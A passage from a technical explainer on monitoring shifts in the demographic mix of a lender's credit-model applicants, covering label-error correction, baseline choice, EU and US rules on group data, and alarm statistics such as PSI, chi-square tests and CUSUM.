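The correction fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1. The method then labels men and women as "women" equally often, so its labels carry no information about gender, and the formula divides by zero. The correction is also unreliable when the sum is only a little above 1. At 1.1, an error of one percentage point in the observed share becomes an error of ten points in the corrected share. The formula can also give an impossible result, such as −0.025 for an observed share of 0.03. This means either that the sample was small or that the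 assumed error rates are wrong for these applicants.

Wrong error rates are probably the most common problem, because the lender has to estimate them from people whose sex it knows. If it tested the method on 100 women and measured a sensitivity of 0.85, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.78 to 0.92. An observed share of 0.45 could then correspond to a true share anywhere from 0.46 to 0.55, even if the lender knows the specificity exactly.

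The error rates can also change as the applicants change. If many of the new women have names the method does not recognise, sensitivity might fall to 0.70. A true share of 0.50 then appears as 0.375, and a lender that still uses the old sensitivity corrects it only to 0.41. To avoid this, the lender would have to recheck the labels on a sample of recent applicants.

Some measures of accuracy change with the makeup of the population, even when the method works as well as before. When women make up 20 percent of applicants, 81 percent of the people labelled as women are women (0.17/0.21), but when they make up half, the figure is 94 percent (0.425/0.45). A vendor's claim that "81 percent of our female labels are correct" therefore depends on the vendor's test population. A lender should ask for sensitivity and specificity instead.

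Wrong labels also hide differences in how the model treats the groups. In the table of 100 applicants in the first section, the model approved 40 percent of women and 60 percent of men, a statistical parity difference of −0.20. Some of those men are labelled as women, and some of the women as men. If these errors are unrelated to the decisions, the approval rate is 44 percent for people labelled as women and 59 percent for people labelled as men. The measured difference is then −0.15, almost a quarter smaller than the true one.

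### Estimating only the group total

The lender can estimate how many applicants are women without knowing which ones are. Computer scientists call this task quantification, and the correction above is one of its simplest methods. In *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2023), Alessandro Fabris and colleagues applied quantification to fairness. They trained a model to predict the sensitive attribute, using a separate dataset that recorded it. They then used the model to estimate each group's share among people with favourable and with unfavourable decisions, and calculated the gap between groups from those shares.

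The model approved 56 of the same 100 applicants and refused 44. With the error rates above, the name-based method would label 16.4 percent of the approved applicants and 26.8 percent of the refused applicants as women. The correction changes these figures to 14.3 and 27.3 percent, or 8 approved women and 12 refused women. Women's approval rate is therefore 8/20 = 0.40, which is correct, although the lender still cannot tell which applicants are women.

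Fabris and colleagues found quantification more robust to changes in the data than counting predicted labels. They also see a privacy advantage, since an organisation that never tries to label individuals accurately has less opportunity to misuse the labels. This advantage is only partial, because the software still makes a prediction about each person before combining the results. The method also needs the software's error rates to be the same for approved and refused applicants. If a lender tends to approve women with common English first names, which the software classifies more accurately, the estimates will be wrong.

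### Choosing the baseline

Once a lender knows its live shares, it can compare them with several baselines and reach opposite conclusions. Take a lender whose recent applicants are 20 percent women:

| Baseline | Share of women in baseline | What the comparison can tell the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.20 | Whether the model learned from a similar mix |
| Test data | 0.50 | Whether overall accuracy before release still applies |
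| Applicants a year earlier | 0.26 | Whether the people who apply have changed |
| Population eligible to apply | 0.48 | Whether some people are not applying |

The live inputs match the training data, but women make up nearly half of the people who could apply, so both under-represent them. The lender's advertising, branch locations or reputation for refusing women may be the reason. An alarm that compares live inputs only with the training data would never go off, and retraining on recent applicants would still leave the model with too few records about women.

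The training data is still the right baseline for a lender who wants to know whether the model is working on unfamiliar people. But lenders usually train on loans they made, because only borrowers have a repayment record. In the table of 100 applicants, women were 20 percent of the applicants but only 8 of the 56 who got a loan, or 14 percent. If the lender trains its next model on those loans and the next 100 applicants are just like the last, it will find a mismatch of six percentage points caused by its own past decisions. Anyone who counts groups in training data should count the records that went into training, after any filtering or reweighting, and not the original file.

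Test data matters because developers may use it to promise a certain average error. As the example of groups A and B showed, that average changes with the demographic mix even when neither group's error does. A lender can avoid this dependence by asking for each group's error separately.

Earlier applicants are the best baseline for noticing sudden events, such as a new advertising campaign or a broken web form. Using the same month of the previous year also removes seasonal patterns. But a baseline that moves forward with time can hide a slow change. If women's share falls by one percentage point a month, from 20 to 8 percent over a year, each comparison with the previous month will show a difference of only one point. A lender that uses a moving baseline therefore needs a fixed one as well.

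The eligible population is the hardest baseline to define. A lender might count all adults in the area, only those in work, or only those who have spent two years with one employer. Each restriction brings the population closer to the people the lender would approve, but it may also remove women for the same reasons that make the lending rule questionable, such as time away from work to raise children. There is a case for applying legal requirements, such as a minimum age, and leaving out the lender's own, at least until the lender has shown that they predict repayment.

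American courts have dealt with this problem in employment cases. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court considered a suburban school district near St. Louis where 3.7 percent of the teachers hired over two years were black. Black teachers made up 15.4 percent of qualified teachers in the county and city combined, but 5.7 percent in the county alone. Comparison with the combined area suggested discrimination, while comparison with the county alone made the evidence much weaker. The Court sent the case back for the trial court to decide which area was the proper comparison.

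### European rules on group data

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 10*, a consolidated text from July 2026, requires the data used to train, validate and test these systems to be "sufficiently representative" for their intended purpose. Where applicable, the data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups the system is intended to be used on. Developers have to identify gaps in the data and examine it for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The article sets no minimum share for any group and does not require equal numbers. But because it refers to the people a system is intended for, showing only that the training data matches a lender's past customers is probably not enough.

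The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. A lender controls what it asks applicants, and its advertising influences who applies, but it does not choose its applicants. It is therefore unclear how far the duty extends to their demographic mix.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for credit scoring and similar uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly after that, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An influx of new applicants does not change a model's design,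 so on a plain reading it would not end the exemption.

The Omnibus also changed the rules on sensitive data. European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. A lender can therefore count women under the ordinary privacy rules but needs a specific legal ground to count people by race. Guessing race from a surname probably won't avoid the restriction, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the same protection covers data from which someone can deduce a sensitive fact.

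The original AI Act allowed only the providers of high-risk systems, meaning the organisations that develop them or have them developed, to use such data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus replaced that provision, Article 10(5), with a broader one, Article 4a, which also allows deployers of those systems and providers and deployers of other AI systems to use the data. The new permission took effect on 27 July 2026, well before the duties it is meant to support.

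The organisation may process the data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must secure and pseudonymise the data, restrict who sees it, record why the data was needed and not share it with other parties. That last condition may rule out sending applicants' names to an outside company that estimates race. The organisation must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. To keep past figures for monitoring, a lender could store monthly totals for each group and delete the individual records, as long as the groups are too large for the totals to identify anyone.

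Article 4a expressly does not require deployers to look for bias, or require anyone to look for it in systems outside the high-risk category. A lender that uses someone else's credit model may collect data on race to check for bias but does not have to.

The original text of *Article 72*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release by collecting and analysing performance data throughout their lifetime. The European Union kept the requirement for a monitoring plan but changed what the Commission must supply. The Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template, only three months before the rules for credit scoring begin. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, points out that the monitoring rules do not specify what should trigger a review.

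### American rules on group data

In the United States, a law against lending discrimination also limits lenders' ability to measure it. Regulation B, which implements the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask applicants for their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. A form may invite applicants to choose a title such as Ms. or Mr. if it makes clear that this is optional. Lenders may also ask as part of a "self-test", a study designed to check their own compliance with the act. Because the ban covers asking for this information rather than estimating it, methods such as BISG are common in consumer lending.

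For home loans the rule is nearly the reverse. Regulation B requires lenders to ask anyone applying for a mortgage to buy or refinance their main home about their ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age. Applicants may decline, in which case the lender must note their ethnicity, race and sex as far as possible from their appearance or surname. Mortgage records can therefore mix applicants' own answers with loan officers' guesses, and the proportion of guesses may change when more people apply online. An analyst should separate the answers from the guesses before comparing one year with another.

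Under New York City's Local Law 144, as Liu describes it, employers may use software to help choose whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the previous year. The city's implementing rules, adopted in 2023, require selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, which is the disparate impact ratio under another name. The published summary must give the number of applicants in each group and the number whose group is unknown, and the city's guidance does not allow auditors to infer the missing data. Readers can compare the applicant mix in one year's summary with the next, but the law does not require a comparison with the tool's training data.

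Colorado has moved away from compulsory testing. Its 2024 act called for an impact assessment when an organisation started using a high-risk system, every year after that, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on 14 May, replaces that act for decisions made from 1 January 2027 and does not call for these assessments. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the state's attorney general said he would not enforce the old act over the summer of 2026.

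The new act covers lending, along with jobs, housing, insurance and several other fields. Developers must describe the categories of data they used for training, to the extent known, and give instructions for monitoring. A description such as "loan applications and credit histories" might satisfy the first requirement without showing how many of the records came from women. Lenders must tell applicants that they use such a system, explain a refusal within 30 days and offer human review where commercially reasonable. They must also keep compliance records for three years, but the act does not require these to include anyone's sex or race. Colorado's anti-discrimination law remains in force, and complying with the new act is no defence against a claim under it, so lenders still have a reason to monitor group outcomes even though the new act does not require them to.

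The audits required in New York and under Colorado's old act happen on a schedule or when the system changes. Liu argues that changes in the world should also trigger them, using evidence from property taxes in Cook County, Illinois. The county revalues homes every three years, and owners of cheaper homes have long paid too much because their valuations were too high relative to sale prices. In the southern suburbs, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods between 2017 and 2022, but rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. This reduced the distortion by nearly a fifth before the county changed any valuations. The study measures unfairness mainly by home price and covers only one county, but a lender's applicants can also change between annual audits. Fixed dates are easier to enforce, however, and audits triggered by events require someone to monitor those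 events.

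## Computing the comparison and setting an alarm

Once the lender has group data and a baseline, it can compare its live applicants with its training data. The arithmetic is simple, but group shares vary a little every week by chance, so the lender also has to decide how large a difference should raise an alarm.

1. Fix the groups. The lender lists its categories, including "no answer", and codes them the same way in both datasets.
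2. Compute the baseline shares. Women account for 2,000 of the 10,000 training records, so their share is 0.20.
3. Choose a window, the set of recent cases that the live figure covers. Here it is the last 250 applications.
4. Compute the live shares. Women sent 70 of the 250 applications, so their share is 0.28.
5. Compare the two sets of shares.
6. Apply an alarm rule, which should also name the person who must respond.

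The lender should write down the groups and the alarm rule before it looks at the live data. Otherwise it could almost always find a grouping that looks alarming, or a rule that sets off no alarm.

### One change, six statistics

| Statistic | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in shares | 0.28 − 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Ratio of shares | 0.28/0.20 | 1.4 |
| Class imbalance | (8,000 − 2,000)/10,000 in training, (180 − 70)/250 live | 0.60 in training, 0.44 live |
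| Two-sample z-test | 0.08/0.0257 | 3.1 |
| Chi-square | (70 − 50)²/50 + (180 − 200)²/200 | 10.0 |
| Population stability index | 0.08 × ln(0.28/0.20) − 0.08 × ln(0.72/0.80) | 0.035 |

The difference in shares is the easiest figure to explain. The ratio is more useful for small groups, because a rise from 0.01 to 0.03 is only two percentage points but triples the group's share.

*Class Imbalance (CI)*, a metric from the Amazon Web Services (AWS) documentation, is the difference between two groups' sizes divided by their total. When women are subtracted from men, CI equals 1 − 2π, where π is the share of women, so it contains the same information as the share. The lender should always subtract women from men, because subtracting the smaller group from the larger would give 0.60 for both 80 percent women and 80 percent men.

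None of these three figures depends on how many cases the lender counted. The two-sample z-test does, because it divides the difference by its standard error, the typical size of a difference that arises by chance:

z = (0.28 − 0.20) / √(p(1 − p)(1/10,000 + 1/250))

Here p is the share of women in the two datasets combined, 2,070/10,250 = 0.202. The standard error is 0.0257, so the difference is about 3.1 standard errors. If both datasets came from the same population, a difference at least this large would occur about 0.2 percent of the time.

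The chi-square test works for any number of groups. For each group, the lender squares the difference between the observed and expected counts, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. At the training share, the lender expects 50 women and 200 men, and the sum is 8 + 2 = 10. With two groups, chance alone gives a value above 6.63 only 1 percent of the time.

Suppose the lender also expects 125, 75, 37.5 and 12.5 applicants in four age groups, from youngest to oldest, and receives 115, 70, 40 and 25. The chi-squared statistic is 13.8, which is above the 1 percent limit of 11.3 for four groups. The oldest group contributes 12.5 of the 13.8, so the lender can start by checking that group. The chi-squared test becomes unreliable when expected counts fall below about five.

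### PSI and its customary alarm levels

The population stability index (PSI) is a single number for how far one set of shares has moved from another. It is the sum over all groups of

(live share − baseline share) × ln(live share / baseline share)

In lending, PSI is the most widely used measure of this kind. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name and the usual alarm levels to a 1994 work by Lewis. A PSI below 0.1 requires no action, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may require rebuilding the model.

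By that rule, the rise from 0.20 to 0.28 needs no action, although the z-test shows that a rise this large would be unlikely by chance. The share of women would have to reach about 0.34 before PSI passed 0.1. Changes in small groups are even easier to miss. PSI is 0.028 if a group grows from 2 to 5 percent of applicants, and 0.057 if it shrinks from 2 to 0.1 percent.

The usual PSI thresholds also don't depend on the number of cases or categories. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 cases in ten equally common categories, with no change in the population. PSI still reached 0.25 in 24 percent of the samples, compared with 2 percent when there were five categories.

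Both problems come from the alarm levels, not from PSI itself. When nothing has changed and the sample is reasonably large, the number of cases times PSI behaves like the chi-square statistic. In this example, this product is 250 × 0.035 = 8.8, above the 1 percent limit of 6.63. The lender could therefore set its PSI alarm at 6.63/250 = 0.027.

The lender could also find the alarm level by simulation. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. The lender draws many random samples of 250 from the baseline shares, computes PSI for each, and sets the alarm at the value that only 1 percent of the samples' PSI values exceed. The same method works for almost any other statistic.

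PSI has no finite value when a group is missing from one of the datasets, because the formula then takes the logarithm of zero or divides by zero. Software works around this in ways that give very different results. The formula in Potgieter and colleagues leaves out any group with no live cases. If the lender had no female applicants, this would give a PSI of only 0.045, below the first alarm level. Replacing the zero with 0.001 gives 1.10, and with 0.0001 gives 1.56. A separate rule for empty groups is safer. The lender could raise an alarm whenever a group expected to have at least ten members has none, or when anyone applies from a group that was absent from the training data.

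It is also easy to enter shares as percentages instead of proportions, which makes PSI 100 times larger. *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses percentages, such as 16.54 instead of 0.1654, and reports a PSI of 2.96 for the change in US cancer patients' ages between 2000 and 2016. The paper classes this change as significant, but on the scale that the usual alarm levels assume, the PSI is 0.03, well below 0.1.

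### Small changes in large windows

A z-test or chi-square test has the opposite weakness. With many cases, it can flag a change too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men rises from 50 to 50.5 percent in a sample of 100,000. If the baseline share is exact, this rise is 3.16 standard errors, and the test rejects the hypothesis of no change. The rise from 0.20 to 0.28 in 250 cases is also 3.16 standard errors under the same assumption. The evidence of some change is equally strong in both examples, but few lenders would act on half a percentage point.

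The same thing happens with real data. In the cancer records that Lu and colleagues used, men made up 48.0 percent of patients in 2018 and 48.4 percent in 2019. With about 300,000 patients in each year, this difference is 3.2 standard errors.

A lender can avoid such alarms by deciding how much change it will tolerate. Suppose it accepts a move of five percentage points either way, so that any share of women from 0.15 to 0.25 is tolerable. It then calculates a 95 percent confidence interval for the live share:

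0.28 ± 1.96 × √(0.28 × 0.72/250) = 0.22 to 0.34

Because this interval overlaps the tolerated range, the lender cannot be confident that the share has moved too far. The same share in a window of 900 applicants would give an interval of 0.251 to 0.309, which lies just outside the range and would set off the alarm. If the lender guesses sex from first names, it should widen the interval to allow for wrong guesses.

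The lender can combine the two tests into three levels. Green means no detectable change, or an interval entirely within the tolerated range. Red means an interval entirely outside it. Amber covers everything else, including the example of 70 women among 250 applicants, and calls for closer monitoring.

Potgieter and colleagues also propose green, amber and red levels based on a tolerated shift. But their recommended tolerance is a multiple of the standard error, so it shrinks as the window grows, and large windows again set off alarms over trivial shifts. With the multiple of 0.7 from their banking examples, the lender would tolerate a shift of 1.8 percentage points in a window of 250 but only 0.09 points in a window of 100,000.

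The tolerance has to depend on the consequences of a change. In the earlier example of groups A and B, where the model predicts 49 for everyone, each increase of five percentage points in B's share raises the average error by 0.4. A lender could decide how much extra error it would accept and calculate the increase in B's share that would produce it. If the lender already knows that the model performs badly for a group, it should tolerate less growth in that group's share.

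### How many cases to put in a window

When a group's true share is 0.20, the standard error of its observed share in a window of n cases is √(0.20 × 0.80/n). About 95 percent of windows of 250 cases give a share within 5 percentage points of the truth. The margin is 2.5 points with 1,000 cases and 1.2 with 4,000, so halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

A window of 250 is rather small even for the change in this example. If the true share rises to 0.28, a test at the 1 percent level will detect the rise in about 70 percent of windows. The lender would need about 400 cases per window to detect it 90 percent of the time, and about 6,100 to detect a rise to 0.22 as reliably. At 50 applications a day, it would collect 400 cases in eight days and 6,100 in four months.

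A longer window can make a recent change harder to detect, because it mixes new cases with old ones. Suppose the share jumps from 0.20 to 0.28 and 250 people then apply. A window of 250 contains only the new applicants and should show a share of about 0.28, which is 3.2 standard errors above the baseline. A window of 1,000 still contains 750 earlier applicants and should show about 0.22, or 1.6 standard errors above it. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *E-detectors* that the best length depends on how large the change will be. The lender doesn't know that in advance, but it can run a short and a long window side by side, as long as it allows for the extra false alarms.

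Small groups need much longer windows. If a group makes up 2 percent of applicants, a window of 250 will contain five of its members on average, and between one and nine in 96 percent of windows. Ten or more members, enough to suggest that the group's share had at least doubled, appear by chance in about 3 percent of windows, and about one window in 156 contains none. The lender needs a window of 2,500 applicants to expect even 50 members.

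These calculations assume that each application is independent of the others. If an employer sends 40 of its staff to the lender in one week, most of them men, the share of women will vary more than the formula predicts. The lender can check this by calculating the share in many past windows from a quiet period and comparing the spread of those shares with the standard error.

### False alarms from repeated tests

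A test at the 1 percent level gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time when nothing has changed. A lender that runs it hourly, or 720 times in a 30-day month, can expect about seven false alarms. At 50 applications a day, each hourly test also shares nearly all its cases with the one before, so false alarms will come in runs, and several in a row are not independent evidence of a change.

A stricter level reduces false alarms but makes the test less sensitive. To limit hourly tests to about one false alarm a year, the lender would need a threshold of roughly 3.9 standard errors. With 250 cases, the share of women would then have to reach almost 0.30 to set off the alarm, and the lender would miss the rise to 0.28 more often than not. Testing once for every 250 new applicants, or every five days, would give fewer than one false alarm a year at the 1 percent level.

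Watching the figures continuously and stopping as soon as they look significant has the same effect as testing every hour. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) explains that ordinary tests do not allow this practice, which statisticians call "peeking", though sequential methods do.

### A running score for each new applicant

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a sequential method that updates a score after every case and needs no window. The lender first chooses a change that it wants to detect, such as a rise in women's share from 0.20 to 0.28. Each applicant then has a factor, which is the probability of that applicant's sex after the change divided by the probability before it. The factor is 0.28/0.20 = 1.4 for a woman and 0.72/0.80 = 0.9 for a man. In the version that Shin and colleagues describe, the rule is

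new score = factor × (old score or 1, whichever is larger)

The score starts at 0. Each update multiplies the current score, or 1 if the score is below 1, by 0.9 for a man or 1.4 for a woman. If the first applicant is a man, the score becomes 0.9. Two women then raise it to 1.4 and 1.96, and another man lowers it to 1.76. The alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold.

While the share of women is still 0.20, the average factor is 0.20 × 1.4 + 0.80 × 0.9 = 1, so, as in a fair bet, the score's expected value does not change. Once the share is 0.28, the score tends to grow by about 1.8 percent per applicant.

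Two numbers describe how well such an alarm performs. The average run length is the average number of cases before a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the detection delay is the number of cases between a real change and the alarm. Shin and colleagues prove that, with a threshold of 10,000, the average run length is at least 10,000 cases, or 200 days for this lender. If the score grows by 1.8 percent per applicant, it reaches the threshold after roughly 500 applicants.

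That guarantee is very cautious, since the true average run length with this threshold is about 700,000 cases by a standard approximation. A threshold of about 140 would give the intended 10,000 and shorten the delay to roughly 270 applicants. The lender should confirm the lower threshold by simulating many streams of applicants with a constant share of 0.20. The window with 70 women among 250 applicants would raise the score from 1 to about 98, which is close to the lower threshold but not enough for an alarm.

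A score designed for one change may barely respond to others. With these factors, the score tends to grow only once the share of women passes 0.24. Detecting a fall to 0.12 requires a second score, with factors of 0.6 for women and 1.1 for men. Shin and colleagues show that averaging several such scores keeps the same guarantee, so the lender can watch for large and small changes in both directions at once.

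Restarting the score at 1 matters because the score tends to fall while the share is unchanged. Without the restart, 1,000 applicants at the old share would typically reduce the score to less than a ten-millionth. After a change, it would then take about 1,100 more applicants for the score to reach even 20.

Chugg and colleagues test for a gap in a model's predictions with a bet that never restarts. An imaginary gambler starts with wealth of 1 and looks at one man and one woman at a time. With a stake of one half, her wealth rises by half if the model approves only the man and falls by half if it approves only the woman. If the approval rates are equal, the chance that her wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often she checks. The actual method sets each stake using only past results. This method suits an audit that should end in a verdict, while CUSUM suits an alarm that has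 to run for years. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) also builds a tolerance into a sequential test, and finds that an audit's outcome depends on the statistical protocol and the auditor's access as well as on the model.

CUSUM's guarantee holds only if the baseline share is correct. If the true share before any change is 0.21, the average factor is 1.005 instead of 1, so the bet slightly favours the gambler and false alarms become more frequent. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the baseline from a limited sample and proves that the guarantee holds as that sample grows. In its experiments, the method controlled false alarms effectively with samples as small as 30. Those experiments used streams of text and images and a different kind of bet, so 30 records may not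 be enough for a lender's baseline.

### Seasons, many groups and combinations

Some changes repeat every week or year. Suppose the lender receives the same number of applications every day, and women send 18 percent of them on weekdays and 25 percent at weekends. The weekly share is 20 percent, but a two-day window will show a rise every weekend, so windows should cover whole weeks.

To account for yearly patterns, the lender can vary the expected share by month. If women's share is normally 0.26 in September, the chi-square test should use an expected count of 65 women among 250 September applicants instead of 50. The CUSUM factors for a rise of eight percentage points become 0.34/0.26 = 1.31 for women and 0.66/0.74 = 0.89 for men. A September share from a single year is uncertain, so it is better to use several years. The lender still needs the fixed comparison with the training data.

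Testing many groups separately raises the chance of a false alarm. With the 48 combinations of sex, race and age from the earlier example, independent tests at the 1 percent level would give at least one false alarm in about 38 percent of rounds. The Bonferroni correction, which Lu and colleagues apply, divides the level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.02 percent, or a threshold of about 3.7 standard errors. The lender could instead run a single chi-square test across all the groups and look at each group's contribution if the total is too high.

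Testing each attribute separately can miss a change. Suppose young women, older women, young men and older men each make up 25 percent of the training data. Among live applicants, young women and older men each make up 35 percent, while older women and young men each make up 15 percent. Half the applicants are still women and half are still young, so neither attribute shows any change. Lu and colleagues suggest joining the attributes into a single variable with one category for each combination, which would reveal the change.

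However, a window of 250 people spread evenly over the 48 combinations has only about five in each. The lender can merge rare combinations, if it does so before looking at the live data, or check them every few months over a longer window. With the method of Zhou and colleagues, the lender could also use past applicants to choose which combination to bet on next. The false-alarm guarantee would still hold as long as that choice did not depend on the baseline sample or the next applicant.

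### What monitoring tools compute

TrustyAI can track group shares with its identity metric, which is the average of a chosen field over recent cases. The user chooses the model, the field and the number of cases (250 in the demonstration). The average is a group share only if every value in the field is 0 or 1. If race is coded from 1 to 4, the average is meaningless, and the user needs a separate 0-or-1 field for each category.

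The demonstration plots this average on a chart without a test or an alarm rule, so the user has to judge how much movement matters. With a true share of 0.80 and 250 cases, values between 0.75 and 0.85 are ordinary. TrustyAI calculates the statistical parity difference separately, over a window that the demonstration sets to 5,000 cases. The two charts can therefore respond to the same change at very different speeds.

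Amazon SageMaker Clarify, an AWS tool, focuses on gaps in predictions. AWS's *Bias drift for models in production* gives DPPL as an example, which is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. The user sets an allowed range, such as −0.1 to 0.1, and a schedule, such as every two days. Clarify calculates the gap for each window and estimates a confidence interval by bootstrapping, or recalculating the gap on many random samples drawn from the same window. It raises an alert only if the interval and the allowed range do not overlap.

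This rule prevents many false alarms, but the absence of an alert is weak evidence of fairness. Suppose a window contains 200 men and 50 women, and the model approves 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women. The gap is 0.20, twice the limit, but its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.35, so Clarify would not raise an alert. With the same rates and mix, an alert would require nearly 600 applicants. AWS takes an overlap to mean that the true value is likely to be within the allowed range, which is too generous when the estimate itself is far outside it.

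Clarify's monitoring jobs also report class imbalance, according to AWS's *CloudWatch Metrics for Bias Drift Analysis*, so a user can track the mix of live inputs. For the lender, the tolerated shares of 0.15 to 0.25 correspond to class imbalance values of 0.70 to 0.50. When a calculation fails, according to the same page, the system publishes infinity as a number with more than 100 digits and does not publish errors that include null values. A group that disappears could therefore show up as a huge spike or a gap in the chart, so the lender should also set an alarm for missing values.

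AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to its *Clarify availability change*, and closed Model Monitor, which runs the scheduled checks, on the same day. Existing customers can still use both, but AWS plans no new features. It recommends open-source monitoring code instead and describes Clarify's bias metrics as standard arithmetic that users can program themselves.

The replacement code suggested in AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* needs careful settings. It calculates PSI and another measure of change for every feature. One version raises an alert by default only when more than 30 percent of the features have changed. In a loan model with 11 inputs, like the one in TrustyAI's demonstration, a change in the sex feature alone would affect 9 percent of them and cause no alert. Another version has a default limit of 5 percent and lets the user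 name critical features that trigger an alert whenever they change. If the model does not use sex, the lender has to add it to the monitoring data first.

To monitor bias, AWS suggests calculating approval and error rates for each group and sending an alert when a gap crosses a threshold that the user sets. Databricks' documentation page *Monitor fairness and bias for classification models* describes similar comparisons between a chosen group and everyone else. Neither includes a confidence interval in the alert rule. A lender that moves from Clarify to a plain threshold would therefore have to add one to avoid many more false alarms from small data windows.

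## What a mismatch shows and what it does not

An alarm on group shares means the mix of applicants has changed. The lender still does not know whether the model treats women worse than men, or worse than it used to. If the additional women resemble those who applied before, a fixed model will approve the same fraction of women as before and make mistakes about them at the same rates, however many apply.

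### Why the gap does not depend on the shares

A group's approval rate is a sum over all possible sets of features x:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Σ P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x) × P(X = x | A = a)

The first factor is the model's decision about a person with features x, which stays the same unless the lender changes the model. The second is the fraction of the group with those features, which by definition does not change in a pure demographic shift. So the group's approval rate does not change either. The group's share of all applicants, P(A = a), does not appear in the equation.

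The true-positive rate has the same form, but its second factor covers only the group members who would repay, P(X = x | Y = 1, A = a). For the false-positive rate, that factor covers only those who would default. A pure demographic shift doesn't change either rate or the positive predictive value, so all five measures from the first section keep their values.

The table of 100 applicants can serve as a check. Suppose the number of women rises from 20 to 320 while the number of men stays at 80, so that women's share goes from 0.2 to 0.8. The model still approves 40 percent of women (128 of 320), including 70 percent of those who would repay (112 of 160) and 10 percent of those who would default (16 of 160). The statistical parity difference (SPD) is still −0.20. But the model now refuses 48 women who would have repaid, up from 3.

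The argument holds only if the whole decision rule stays fixed, and a lender with a limited budget may change that rule without changing the model. Suppose 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women score above the threshold, and the lender can fund 440 loans per 1,000 applicants. When women are 20 percent of applicants, 560 people qualify. If the lender picks among them at random, it approves 47 percent of men and 31 percent of women, a gap of 16 points. When women are 80 percent of applicants, 440 people qualify and all of them get loans, so the approval rates are 60 and 40 percent, a gap of 20 points.

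The gap and the shares must also concern the same attribute. *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) uses T for the attribute whose shares change and S for the attribute on which the model has to be fair. If T is race and S is sex, a demographic shift keeps the distribution of features, outcomes and sex constant within each race. The distribution of features and outcomes among women can still change, because the mix of races among women is different. A guarantee of equal treatment by sex can then fail, just as a rise in the share of women opened a gap between races in the earlier example.

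Giguere and colleagues tested several training methods on US census records and the exam results of Brazilian university students. Models trained with earlier methods sometimes broke their fairness guarantees after a demographic shift. This is consistent with the invariance argument, which applies only to gaps between the groups whose shares changed.

### Reading a gap from totals

Although the gap stays the same, the overall approval rate usually changes, following r₀ + π(r₁ − r₀) from the first section. In an example from Taturyan and colleagues, a model approves 80 percent of group 0 and 40 percent of group 1. If group 1's share rises from 20 to 60 percent, the overall rate falls from 72 to 56 percent. Each percentage point added to group 1's share lowers the overall rate by 0.4 points, because the groups' rates differ by 40 points.

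Taturyan and colleagues use this relation to define fairness. They call a model fair if its overall rate stays the same when the mix changes, and they measure unfairness as the most that changing the mix could change that rate. The largest change comes from going from a population with no members of group 1 to one made up entirely of group 1, and its size is |r₁ − r₀|. Their definition is therefore equivalent to demographic parity.

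Other measures work the same way. The overall true-positive rate is an average of the men's and women's rates, weighted by each group's share of the applicants who would repay. The larger the gap between the two rates, the more a change in those shares shifts the average. In the lender's table both rates are 0.70, so the overall rate is 0.70 at any mix, even though the overall approval rate would be 20 points lower for an all-female pool than for an all-male one.

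A lender could run the formula backwards to estimate a gap without knowing any applicant's sex. It needs only the overall approval rate and an estimate of women's share in two periods:

(0.56 − 0.72) / (0.6 − 0.2) = −0.40

This can make up for missing group data only if nothing changed within the groups. Suppose the model approves 72 percent of both groups, and a recession then lowers both rates to 56 percent just as group 1's share rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The overall rates are the same as in the earlier example, so the formula still gives −0.40, even though there is no gap. Conversely, the 40-point gap may be real while a boom raises both groups' rates by 16 points, to 96 and 56 percent. The overall rate then stays at 72 percent, and the formula gives zero.

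Without the assumption, the totals do little to narrow the range of possible gaps. An overall rate of 0.56 with a share of 0.6 is compatible with any gap from −0.73 to 0.93. The estimate is also very sensitive to unrelated changes when the share has hardly moved. If the share rose by only 5 percentage points, an unrelated one-point fall in the overall approval rate would change the estimated gap by 20 points.

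Using more than two periods helps somewhat. Under a pure demographic shift, the overall rates should lie on a straight line when the lender plots them against the share. If they do not, something else has changed. A straight line gives the lender some support for its estimate, although another cause that moved in step with the share would also produce a straight line.

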